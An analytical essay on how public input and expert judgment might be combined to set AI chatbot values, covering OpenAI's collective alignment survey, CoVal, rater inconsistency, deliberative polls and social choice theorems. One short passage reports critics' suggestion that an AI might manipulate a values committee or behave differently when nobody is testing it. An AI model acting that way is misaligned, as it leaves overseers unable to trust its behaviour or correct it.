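OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey to find out where people disagreed with the company's Model Spec, a public document setting out how its models should behave. The survey covered about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, they ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contestable subjects and explained their choices.

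The model GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. The Model Spec leaves a lot open to interpretation, and OpenAI warns that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model read it. Some of the agreement may therefore show only that the model is good at predicting what people like, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the document people endorsed.

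The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model drafted changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, one change makes clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns.

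OpenAI held back two changes that many participants wanted. One would have allowed more political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI thought could lead to targeting on a huge scale. OpenAI's campaign rules still prohibit individualized messages. The other would have allowed erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said needed more work on safeguards. Two months later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would soon get it, according to *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025). The survey may not have influenced this decision much, because OpenAI already intended to move in that direction.

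OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling participants on political targeting. The participants had judged single replies, and nobody had asked them to imagine a million such messages. But the company could have explained the risk and asked them again. Instead, it decided internally and didn't check its final proposals with them either.

In the follow-up *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (January 2026) tried to find out why people preferred the replies they did. They published about 15,000 criteria for judging replies to 986 prompts, some written in advance and some by participants. People rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). In the full version, a reply's score depends on the criteria it meets, each weighted by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it.

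The fourth root keeps unusual views in the data, but it also lets one person who cares strongly count as much as 16 people who care moderately. A criterion that 16 people rated at an average of 5 has a weight of 10, and so does one that a single person wrote and rated 10. Participants didn't see one another's additions, so each added criterion was rated only by the person who wrote it.

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 982 people, including 297 who hadn't taken part before. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two replies a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking about 75 percent of the time, so they predict a group's preferences better than an individual's.

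OpenAI said in 2026 that it was still investing in collective alignment. But when it trained models that year to show beneficial traits, it chose the traits itself. It called these traits a starting point for research and said that deciding which values AI should ultimately have requires "societal deliberation and collective input".

### What people say when asked for values

Every statement in these projects expresses a wish about how a chatbot should behave, so in one sense they are all evaluative. But they differ in what someone would need to know to carry them out:

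| What participants asked for | What carrying it out requires | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Respect human autonomy | Deciding how much to leave to the user | Evaluative |
| Treat everyone equally well | Deciding what equal treatment demands when people's needs differ | Evaluative |
| Answer as accurately as possible | Knowing the subject | Factual |
| Give examples of places that have tried a universal basic income | Knowing the history | Factual |
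| Promote good mental health | Predicting how a reply affects people, and deciding what good mental health is | Mixed |
| Outline the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal | Measuring its effects, and deciding whose advantage counts | Mixed |
| Consider a basic income that prevents starvation but doesn't cover every bill, so that people still have an incentive to work | Predicting who would keep working, and deciding how much help is enough | Mixed |

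The first, second, third and fifth requests come from the 2023 constitution, and the others come from CoVal. Even the factual requests express a value, because wanting accuracy is a value. But once the public has asked for accuracy, it has no special role in judging whether an answer is accurate. Huang and colleagues found that the public's constitution emphasized objectivity and impartiality more than Anthropic's did. This is encouraging for the division proposal, because people who could ask for anything often asked for reliable facts.

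The request about basic income is more awkward, because the participant was describing what they wanted in a reply but included a prediction about how people respond to money. Hitzig and colleagues also produced a shorter list of highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. One criterion for the basic income prompt was that a good reply should discuss how a subsistence-level income "can preserve incentives". A participant's economic hypothesis became part of the standard for a good answer without an economist checking it. The request and the prediction would be easy to separate here. The public could ask the chatbot to discuss the effects on work, and economists could judge what it says about them.

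### Raters who contradict themselves

People may also give answers that don't express any settled view, which researchers call non-attitudes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that experiments funded by OpenAI's earlier Democratic Inputs program struggled with frequent shifts in public opinion, biased selection of participants, and polarizing issues. Survey researchers have known about such shifts since the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

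Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for this problem in PRISM and PluriHarms, two collections of ratings on 100-point scales. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor the maximum harm rating in one wording and zero in another. The same person's ratings of nearly identical material differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms, though the paired prompts in PluriHarms were less alike.

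To find out whether inconsistency affects group verdicts, the researchers needed a score for each rater. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes and measured how much a rater's harm ratings varied within each theme. They then drew random sets of the same size from all of that person's ratings and measured how much those varied:

inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / average variance in random sets

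If someone's ratings range from 0 to 100 overall but all fall between 80 and 90 on one theme, their ratio for that theme is far below 1. A ratio near 1 means that their ratings within the theme vary as much as ratings picked at random. Most raters averaged below 1, so they weren't simply guessing.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that much, though Ghafouri and colleagues describe the full 13.2 points as the shift from filtering out inconsistent raters.

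They also report that for 18.6 percent of prompts, filtering reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. This figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting a rating above 50 as "harmful". Panels of consistent raters reversed 17 of the verdicts reached by panels drawn from everyone, and panels of inconsistent raters reversed 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 reversals would be about 11 percent, and the published figure seems to combine both counts. The dataset also concentrates on prompts that people disagree about, where a verdict is easiest to reverse.

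Raters who judge carefully may also score as inconsistent on this ratio. Someone who rates every question about drugs at 95 gets an excellent score, while someone who rates a question about safe doses at 10 and a request for a methamphetamine recipe at 100 gets a much worse one, although the distinction is sensible. This could partly explain why the "inconsistent" raters were more permissive. A developer who removed them might be removing people with a particular view of harm.

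The repeated and reworded prompts are better evidence, because no sensible distinction explains a change from 100 to zero on the reactor. The researchers recommend showing raters some items again later, which would add about 5 to 10 percent to the cost. This would catch people who answer at random, but not someone who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when everyone else takes it to mean "informative".

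Some unstable answers are still informative. One rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. The rater may have first thought the reply was balanced and later thought it was evasive, and both are fair descriptions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, which people form when asked, based on whatever is on their minds. If many value judgments are like this, collecting more quick ratings won't reveal a settled view, because people don't have one yet. Time and information might help them form one.

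### Deliberating before deciding

As Dewey argued, people may want something different once they learn the downsides of their first choice. OpenAI acknowledges that its survey participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. They answered sincerely, but might have answered differently after an hour's discussion.

A mini-public is a group of people chosen by lot or sampling to represent a population. Its members learn about a question and discuss it before giving a judgment. The deliberative polls that Kitcher recommended are one version. In one held in 2019, more than 500 registered US voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and three other subjects. They had balanced briefing materials and could question experts. The political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues found that participants' views changed substantially and that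 supporters of the two parties often moved closer together. A control group that didn't attend answered the same questions, which makes it unlikely that news events caused the changes.

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab applied the method to AI in a forum on chatbots. More than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part. Majorities accepted chatbots that behave like humans or use a person's past conversations, as long as users know about it. Conditions like this are useful to a developer and hard to capture in a ranking of four replies.

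In 2024, fraudsters flooded social media in Taiwan with AI-generated advertisements, including one in which Nvidia's chief executive appeared to give investment advice in Mandarin. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, describes in AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025) how the government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers asking what should be done. A group of 447 citizens, chosen to mirror the population, then deliberated in groups of ten and looked for ideas that people with different views could accept. Tang reports that new laws had unanimous support in parliament within months and that the scam advertisements were gone by 2025.

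This is the clearest case of a public getting what it asked for, although lawmakers made the change, not an AI company. But Tang advocates the method, and the account doesn't say how the citizens' views changed or what else may have reduced the fraud. It was also an easy case because hardly anyone favors fraud. Tang presents it as evidence against leaving alignment to experts. But the citizens were asked what to do as well as what they valued, and the division proposal would have left much of the choice of means to people who know how online advertising works.

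Neither a change of mind nor broad agreement shows that the participants' judgment improved. They may have learned something important, or the organizers may have steered them, as Kitcher's critics feared his tutors would. Organizers can steer people without telling them anything false. Psychologists have found that people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 percent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 percent mortality rate. A panel told that 50 in 1,000 users with sore chests have an emergency may choose a more cautious chatbot than a panel told that 950 in 1,000 don't.

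A developer could measure how much a briefing influences a panel by convening several panels and giving each an accurate briefing prepared by a different group of experts. If all the panels reached similar conclusions about caution, the briefing probably didn't determine the result. If they disagreed, the developer would at least know that the public had no settled answer for a briefing to uncover. This would be expensive, and a company probably wouldn't pay for it unless required to.

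### Whether people can be wrong about human values

These difficulties raise doubts about the premise that the public is the authority on values. Some AI oversight researchers argue that humans are, by definition, more accurate than AI about human values, because nothing is a human value unless humans hold it. They accept that a hurried group of raters may describe its values badly, but claim that an action isn't in line with human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions for judging it.

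This definition seems right, but it excludes only values that no one holds. Almost any reply that a developer is seriously considering, including both replies to the user with the sore chest, would be endorsed by someone. The definition doesn't determine whose endorsement counts, or what to do when the panel is evenly split.

Critics also question whether an account of people's values can be meaningfully "accurate". People's conclusions depend on what they have read and how others present the arguments, and no neutral setting reveals what they really think. People may judge best after careful deliberation, but some might regard their quick reactions as an important part of who they are. On this view, an AI should learn an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement, instead of waiting for people to become consistent.

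The critics add that an AI could in principle predict a committee's verdict. If its predictions were accurate enough, the committee wouldn't need to meet. Manipulating the committee might also be easier for an AI than manipulating a prediction of what its members would say.

Defenders reply that real people would have to check the predictions repeatedly, since values change and an AI might behave differently when nobody is testing it. This is a good reply as long as people can't be sure the predictions are right. But for the division proposal, even a perfect prediction wouldn't fully replace a vote. Citizens may accept a rule they opposed because they got to vote on it, and a correct forecast of how the vote would have gone gives them no similar reason to accept it.

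### The case for moral experts

If ordinary people are inconsistent and poorly informed, a developer might ask moral philosophers instead. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that someone who understands moral concepts, has practice in arguing and has plenty of time to think should reach sound moral conclusions more often than other people. A philosopher might notice, for instance, that a panel's rule on chest pain contradicts its rule on headaches, which takes no special access to moral truth.

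But that skill doesn't determine which of the two rules to change. Philosophers disagree about the main theories of ethics, so a developer can influence the answer by choosing which philosophers to hire. They are also susceptible to the effects that trouble ordinary raters. In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. Moral philosophers can't answer doubts about their reliability the way doctors can, by comparing predictions with what happened to patients.

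Much of what a chatbot has to get right falls outside moral philosophy. Steingrüber and Baum point out that AI systems also need to follow law and social custom, and that people disagree about how to weigh these against moral reasons. Their example is whether someone may stand in the middle of an escalator and block the people behind, which a professor of ethics has no special claim to settle.

Experts have one tool that could help with moral disagreement, a decision rule called maximizing expected choiceworthiness. It assigns each moral theory a probability of being right, scores each action under each theory, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted total. Suppose an adviser gives a view stressing personal freedom a 60 percent chance of being right and a view stressing protection a 40 percent chance. Under the first view, a cautious reply scores 2 and a relaxed one 3.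 Under the second, they score 10 and 0. The cautious reply then gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, and the relaxed one gets 1.8. The rule picks the cautious reply, even though the adviser thinks the view that favors the relaxed one is more likely to be right.

Steingrüber and Baum mention this rule because it could justify a choice of values without a vote. But someone has to choose the probabilities and put the two theories' points on a common scale. If the protective view's 10 became a 1, the cautious reply would get 1.6 and the relaxed one would score higher. Reasonable people will disagree about those numbers for the same reasons they disagreed about caution. The rule therefore makes the experts' assumptions easier to see but doesn't give other people a reason to accept them.

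### What would justify giving the public a say

The most practical argument for public input is that people know best what is good for them. Steingrüber and Baum think it plausible that experts' biases disadvantage some groups, and that members of those groups wouldn't choose to disadvantage themselves. But defenders of public input have to show that it would make people better off, and critics can point to votes in which people seem to have acted against their own interests. The argument is probably strongest for effects people feel directly, such as being frightened by a message, and it is weaker for indirect effects, such as how a chatbot's caution affects the hospital system.

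Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't offer much support for public input either. Real voters rarely meet its conditions, and a group of moral experts could use the same theorem to defend its own votes. The theorem also assumes that the question being voted on has a correct answer, whereas the case for public input starts from doubt about whether value questions do.

Steingrüber and Baum find more promise in the argument that public input prevents illegitimate coercion, meaning that some people restrict others' freedom through an AI system without adequate justification. For this to favor the public over experts, its defenders have to establish four things:

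1. The values built into an AI system can coerce its users.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process would justify it.
4. Leaving the choice to experts couldn't prevent it.

The first is true only when users can't easily go elsewhere, as with the patient whose clinic offers a single chatbot. The second assumes that coercion is normally wrong. This is itself a value judgment, though most people are surer of it than of the values in dispute. The third has two problems. Any democratic process has rules, such as giving everyone an equal vote, and people could reasonably reject those too. And if the process adopts only what everyone can accept, the result may give a chatbot too little guidance. The 75 principles of 2023 suggest this danger is real, since they favor both safety and autonomy without ranking them.

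The fourth claim is the hardest to defend. If people could always choose among several AI systems with different values, experts could design all of them without coercing anyone. But competition wouldn't help people who wait longer in an emergency department because of someone else's chatbot, since they never chose a system. It also wouldn't answer the argument from equal standing, which Steingrüber and Baum barely discuss. A person can object that others decided how much her safety is worth, even if nobody restricted what she could do.

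Steingrüber and Baum conclude that value judgments may need both experts and the public. They divide a value judgment into identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them and reaching a verdict, and suggest that experts and the public could share even the first step. For example, a public panel deciding on chest pain might list fright, lost wages and missed emergencies, and doctors might add the patients waiting in corridors. Steingrüber and Baum also mention letting experts veto the public's reasons. A veto would be reasonable when a reason rests on a factual mistake, but a doctor who thinks fright is trivial could also use it to remove fright from the list.

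## Combining expert predictions with public aims

A panel may have listed what it wants from a chatbot, and doctors may have estimated what each reply would do, but somebody still has to turn these answers into a choice of reply. Konya and colleagues propose a weighted sum:

score of a reply = sum over objectives of (the public's weight on the objective × the experts' estimate of how much the reply changes the chance of achieving it)

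In symbols, φ(H, a) ≈ Σ_j φ(H, j) · Δp*(j | a), where H is the public, a is the reply, j is an objective and Δp* is the best available prediction. The experts' predictions replace the rater's own, which is meant to prevent normative-empirical conflation. The formula also uses a short list of objectives because nobody could ask people about every possible future.

Suppose the panel has two objectives for the user with the sore chest: that the user gets help soon, and that the chatbot respects the user's choice. Reply A sends the user to the emergency department, and Reply B explains the odds and the warning signs. The experts' estimates and the resulting scores might be:

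| Reply | Gets help soon | Choice respected | Score with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | +0.10 | +0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Reply B scores slightly higher under the first pair of weights, and Reply A scores higher under the second. The result changes when the weight on getting help soon passes about 0.64. New evidence can also change it. If the experts raised their estimate of Reply A's effect on getting help from 0.30 to 0.35, Reply A would score 0.13 and win even under the first pair of weights. In either case, the developer would know whether the estimates or the weights had changed.

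Coyne's separate ratings for each quality would still need a step like this to combine them, and Hanson's measure of national welfare would also need weights.

If getting help has a weight of 0.6 and having one's choice respected has a weight of 0.4, raising the chance of getting help by one percentage point is worth as much as raising the chance of having one's choice respected by 1.5 points. Someone who calls getting help "more important" may not intend such an exact trade-off. Others may think a chatbot should never pressure a frightened person, however much good it would do, and no ordinary weight can represent that view. Konya and colleagues add a separate term for such values, based on how well the reply itself upholds them rather than on what happens afterward. A developer could go further and rule out any reply that violates one of these values.

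### A trial on mental health conversations

Experts can't estimate the effects of millions of replies, so Konya and colleagues had them write rules that a model could apply. The trial involved about 600 members of the US public and seven mental health experts. It covered requests for information, non-urgent requests for advice, and messages from people in danger or serious difficulty.

Setting the objectives took four steps. First, about 300 people learned about the kind of conversation the objectives would cover, discussed what makes it difficult, and proposed outcomes and values for a chatbot. They produced more than 1,000 statements. About ten people voted on each, and software predicted how the others would have voted. GPT-4 then drafted objectives from the statements that roughly half or more of every demographic group seemed to support. Second, the experts reworded the drafts in a workshop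 of up to two hours. Third, about 300 people voted on the new wording and ranked the objectives. Fourth, the researchers kept the objectives with more than 75 percent support overall and more than 66 percent in every demographic group, thresholds they call "somewhat arbitrary".

Each kind of conversation ended up with good outcomes, bad outcomes and values, five to seven of each. One good outcome for high-risk conversations was that the user avoids impulsive actions.

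The experts proposed some of the rules, and GPT-4 drafted others from example replies and the experts' explanations of why each was good or bad. The researchers and experts then condensed these into 9 to 27 rules for each kind of conversation. Several experts judged whether each rule would help, hurt or not affect each objective. For example, they expected that a rule against the chatbot giving unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling a user to leave their partner, would prevent impulsive actions.

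The researchers weighted each rule by the share of experts who thought it would help an objective minus the share who thought it would hurt, averaged over all the objectives. GPT-4o then graded how well a reply followed each rule, from −1 to 1, and the reply's score was the weighted average of those grades.

Between 96 and 98 percent of participants supported each set of objectives, and support was 92 to 96 percent even in the least supportive demographic group. An earlier policy on mental health, which the public helped write without separating aims from means, had 76 percent support. To test the scores, mental health experts judged how well 65 replies served the objectives. Their average judgments correlated with the scores at 0.841. A reply the experts considered aligned with the objectives scored higher than one they considered misaligned about 96 percent of the time (an AUC of 0.964).

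### What the trial tested

These results are good evidence that a model applying written rules can closely imitate experts' judgments of whether a reply serves a set of objectives. Since experts wrote the rules and supplied the judgments used to test them, the results don't show whether the predictions were right. Nobody measured whether users who received high-scoring replies acted less impulsively. The public didn't judge any finished replies, so the trial can't show that people who endorsed the objectives would like the replies the rules produced.

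The experts also influenced the public's half of the process by rewording the objectives. The public voted on the new wording and could have rejected it, but it couldn't vote for any idea lost in the workshop. The public participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. They matched the US population fairly well on age, gender and party, but only 19 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52 percent in a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center.

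Konya and colleagues suspect that support rose from 76 percent because people no longer had to agree on predictions. That may be part of the reason, but broad aims are also easier to support than a policy because they don't require anyone to give anything up. Hardly anyone opposes compassion or a better understanding of one's diagnosis. For a fairer comparison, researchers could ask people to endorse the trade-offs too, such as how many users the chatbot may upset to get one more person to call for help.

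The trial didn't use any such trade-offs. Nearly everyone supported every objective, so the researchers set the public's weight on each one to about 1, and all the objectives counted equally. In the sore chest example, equal weights would give Reply A 0.05 and Reply B 0.125. Suppose an editor splits "gets help soon" into "reaches care in time" and "doesn't put off asking for help", and the experts expect the same effects on both. With three equally weighted objectives, Reply A scores 0.13 and Reply B scores 0.12, so Reply A now wins even though nobody has changed their mind. When every objective counts equally, whoever divides up the list therefore influences how much weight each concern gets.

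The participants had ranked the objectives, but the researchers couldn't tell from the ranking alone how much more one objective mattered than another. A person who puts safety first and autonomy second might consider safety slightly more important or ten times as important.

The trial also handled the experts' half more simply than the formula does. It weighted each rule by the share of experts who thought it would help, not by the size of the benefit they expected. A rule that all seven experts think will help a little gets a weight of 1, while a rule that four think will save lives and three think will do nothing gets 0.57. The weights made little difference in this trial. Counting all the rules equally lowered the correlation by only about 0.01, which could easily be chance with 65 replies.

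One smaller result supports asking experts to predict a rule's effects rather than whether they support it. The experts answered both questions, starting with their support. Their support had a slight negative correlation, −0.17 on average, with how useful the rule later proved for scoring replies, while their judgments about its effects had a correlation of 0.23 with that usefulness. Both figures come from a few dozen rules at most, so they are only suggestive. GPT-4 matched the experts' judgments of effects about as well as a single expert did, but not as well as several experts combined.

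### The Denver police bullet

The same kind of calculation helped settle a dispute over police bullets in Denver. In 1974, the city's police wanted to replace their round-nosed handgun bullet, which they said didn't reliably stop a person from shooting back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that such bullets caused far worse injuries. Each side turned to ballistics experts for support.

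Dawes (1979) recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* how the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman tried separating the questions. They thought the policymakers were acting as poor ballistics experts by arguing for particular bullets, while the experts were making social policy. They asked the policymakers what a bullet should accomplish and arrived at three criteria: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three.

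The ratings showed that a bullet could be better at stopping people without causing worse injuries. Stopping someone from firing back depends mostly on the width of the entry wound, whereas serious injury and harm to bystanders depend mostly on how far the bullet penetrates. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting the three criteria equally. The highest-scoring bullet stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to injure people than the one the chief had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

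This result is impressive but fortunate, because the new bullet was better than the old one on every criterion, so both sides could support it without first agreeing on how much injury was acceptable. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were beaten or matched by another on both effectiveness and harm. Any choice of weights would have picked one of those eight, but choosing among them still meant deciding how much harm to accept for more effectiveness. Equal weights also weren't neutral. Serious injury and harm to bystanders rose and fell almost exactly together, so counting both gave penetration about twice the weight of the entry wound.

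Dawes thinks people worry too much about weights, because different weightings often produce nearly the same ranking. If two qualities are uncorrelated, scores that double the weight on one have a correlation of 0.80 with scores that double the weight on the other. But he adds that this agreement depends on the qualities not being negatively correlated. If their correlation were −0.8, the two sets of scores would be uncorrelated. For a chatbot, weights therefore matter little when one reply is both safer and kinder than the rest, but much more when the replies left to choose from gain safety only by pressuring the user.

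### Weighing years of life

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments are worth their cost to Britain's National Health Service, and many of its decisions rely on quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in worse health counts for less. Clinical evidence shows how a treatment changes people's health and how long they live. NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L* explains that the public's judgments determine how much weight those changes get.

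The EQ-5D-5L is a questionnaire on which patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, with five levels for each. The answers form a five-digit profile, from 11111 for no problems to 55555 for the worst level on all five. A scoring table, called a value set, subtracts an amount for each problem. Full health scores 1 and a state as bad as death scores 0 (ISPOR, *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?*, 2026). *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* derives the deductions in the new UK table from the answers of a representative sample of the public.

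An invented example shows how much the table matters. One drug improves a chronic condition for ten years, and another gives people with that condition three more years of life without improving it:

| | Score with the condition | Score after improvement | QALYs from the first drug | QALYs from the second drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old table | 0.50 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| New table | 0.65 | 0.85 | 2.0 | 1.95 |

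Both rows use the same medical evidence. The public in the second row thinks the condition is less bad, so it gives less weight to relieving the condition and more to living longer with it.

Britain is now making a change of this kind. On August 27, 2026, NICE confirmed that it will replace its existing value set with the new one, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a page from the ABPI, the pharmaceutical industry's trade association. The existing set relies on data from the early 1990s, which NICE thinks are unlikely to reflect what people want today. When NICE assessed the likely effects, it found that life-extending medicines for conditions other than cancer mostly became more cost-effective. It also recognized that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out because their treatments may become less cost-effective.

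QALYs show that public weights can influence real decisions on a large scale, and that they can stay in use long after public opinion has changed. A developer could repeat its survey more often than every thirty years, but each new survey would change the replies users get and might disadvantage some users.

The valuations aren't purely value judgments either, because each weight depends partly on someone's prediction or experience of living with a condition. A healthy person judging how bad severe difficulty walking would be has to imagine living with it, and may be wrong. People who live with a condition often rate it less harshly than people who only imagine it. Using patients' ratings would bring in better knowledge of the condition, but patients may have adjusted to losses that they would still give up a lot to avoid.

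The public's valuations also don't determine how much money a QALY is worth. NICE applies separate cost-effectiveness thresholds, which it planned to change on a different timetable from the value set. A chatbot developer could likewise survey the public about safety and choice but not cost. The public would then have no say in whether the chatbot should offer a call with a nurse, which might be better than either reply but cost more.

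### Who decides when objectives conflict

In Denver, the researchers suggested the weights because the officials couldn't agree. In the mental health trial, the weights came from treating near-unanimous support as a sign that the aims were equally important. A developer that wants the public to set the weights has to ask people directly about conflicts between aims.

In the sore chest example, Reply A would get prompt help for 20 more users in every 100 than Reply B, but 35 fewer would have their choice respected. A panel could decide whether this trade-off is worthwhile, and its answers to a dozen such questions would show roughly what weights it accepts. The panel would be judging concrete results instead of dividing 100 points among abstract values. However, it would need the experts' estimates first, so the two groups couldn't work entirely separately. The developer would also have to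 vary the examples, since people who accept a trade-off for chest pain might reject it for a headache.

People will give different answers, and the way a developer combines them can decide the outcome. Suppose 55 percent of the panel put a weight of 0.7 on getting help soon and 45 percent put it at 0.5. The average is 0.61, which favors Reply B because it is below the switching point of 0.64. A majority vote favors Reply A, because 55 percent of the panel are above that point. Averaging gives the minority some influence over every reply, which a majority vote doesn't do in a case like this. Choosing between the two methods is a value question, and the public should probably settle it before seeing which reply each method favors.

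Another option is to let users set their own weights. A user who asks for the odds rather than an instruction could get Reply B, and the panel's weights would apply to everyone else. This seems right for an objective such as respecting choice, which mostly concerns that user. It doesn't work for crowding in the emergency department, because the weights also affect the other people waiting there.

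### Agreement for opposite reasons

Even with weights that everyone accepts, the combined score can reject something that the whole panel wants. Suppose a clinic proposes that its chatbot should always explain the odds before giving advice. One citizen wants more people to visit the clinic and is 90 percent sure that the change will have this effect. Another wants fewer visits and is 90 percent sure of the opposite. Each values the outcome they want at +10 and the other at −12, with no change counting as zero. Each therefore expects:

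0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−12) = 7.8

Both vote for the change. But if the experts think the two outcomes are equally likely, each citizen's expected value at that probability is:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−12) = −1

The divided procedure rejects a proposal that everyone approved, and it would do so whatever probabilities the experts gave. If the experts agreed with the first citizen's 90 percent, that citizen would expect 7.8 and the second −9.8, which again averages −1. Both citizens approve only if each is at least 55 percent sure of a different outcome, so at least one of them has the probabilities wrong.

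The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for agreement that rests on conflicting reasons. In his example, a bridge could be built from a poor country to a richer neighbor. Some people in the poor country consider its traditional way of life backward and want the bridge because they think it will sweep that way of life away. The rest love that way of life and want the bridge because they think it will only bring a little extra convenience. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that their agreement gives an outside funder no reason either to build the bridge or to refuse, because their reasons conflict and the agreement doesn't settle which are right.

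The objectives in a scheme like Chain of Alignment could have the same problem. One of the mental health objectives was that the user feels validated and reassured, "leading to increased confidence and hopefulness". This describes a cause and its effect as well as an aim. Some people might support it because they expect confident users to seek treatment, and others because they expect confident users to manage without treatment. Mongin mentions a general form of this objection, that the outcomes people value are themselves uncertain prospects with consequences nobody has yet seen. Asking participants why they support an objective would reveal some of these disagreements.

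Mongin shows that, under the standard theory of rational choice, two people who assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite order will agree on some choices for opposite reasons. The theory doesn't establish how often real panels face those choices. Such agreement may be rare for chest pain, because hardly anyone wants emergencies to go untreated and people mostly disagree about how much to value caution. It seems more likely on politically divisive questions, where people often disagree about both the aim and the effects.

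### What the theorems rule out

The rejected proposal illustrates a general conflict. The Pareto principle requires society to prefer whatever everyone prefers. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) asked whether a group could satisfy this principle while basing its probabilities only on its members' probabilities and its values only on its members' values. They also required the group to accept any probability on which all its members agree. They proved that any procedure meeting these conditions is dictatorial about beliefs, meaning that the group must adopt one member's probabilities whatever the others think.

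Mongin later proved a related result. Suppose that each person and the official who decides for them are rational in the standard sense, and that the official always honors a strict preference they all share. If the people disagree enough about facts and values, the official has to copy either one person's probabilities or one person's values. In that case, no procedure satisfies a somewhat stronger version of the Pareto principle. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds a similar conflict when people hold a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Even if they all have the same range, a variant of the Pareto principle is incompatible with respecting their tastes.

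These theorems show that a developer who combines experts' predictions with the public's values can't also promise to follow every unanimous preference. The developer can still combine the two with the formula at the start of this section, but the result may go against a unanimous preference.

Economists have since looked for a weaker requirement that a group can meet. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. Both prefer to fight, but only because at least one of them is badly mistaken. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society needn't endorse the duel just because both men want it. They require society to follow unanimous judgments only when people agree on the probabilities involved.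 From this they prove that society's values must be a weighted sum of its members' values, and its probabilities a weighted combination of theirs.

The theorem doesn't fix the weights on beliefs or on values, and the two sets can differ. If the doctors count as members of society, they could get all the weight on beliefs while everyone gets equal weight on values, which is close to the division proposal. But the theorem doesn't determine who should get the weight on beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that this is a question about knowledge, while the choice of a welfare measure is an ethical question, and that one theorem shouldn't have to cover both. They prove separate results for the two questions.

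They also warn that people may agree on a probability only because each lacks what the others know. Mongin had made this point with an urn containing a few white balls among many black ones. Two people each draw a ball without seeing the other's, put it back, and say whether the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd or even. If both draw white, each assumes the other drew black and answers "odd". An observer who hears both answers can work out that both drew white, so the total is even.

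An average of expert estimates can be wrong when each expert has different evidence. Suppose 1 percent of patients have a clot, and each of two independent warning signs multiplies the odds of a clot by ten. If a patient has both signs but two doctors each know about a different one, each doctor will estimate a 9 percent chance of a clot. The average is also 9 percent, but the correct figure is about 50 percent. Experts therefore need to share their evidence before a developer combines their estimates, even when the estimates agree.

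### Whether the developer should honor the vote

Many economists don't consider the loss of unanimity a defect. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue that trade based on different tastes is fine because tastes can't be wrong, whereas trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean that somebody is mistaken. They would count a unanimous preference only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. The two citizens at the clinic fail this test because no single probability makes the change worthwhile for both. Two raters who both send the user with the sore chest to hospital would often pass, even if one fears an emergency more and the other thinks it more likely. Passing shows only that they could both be right about the facts, and the doctors may still find that the probability is too low to justify the choice for one of them.

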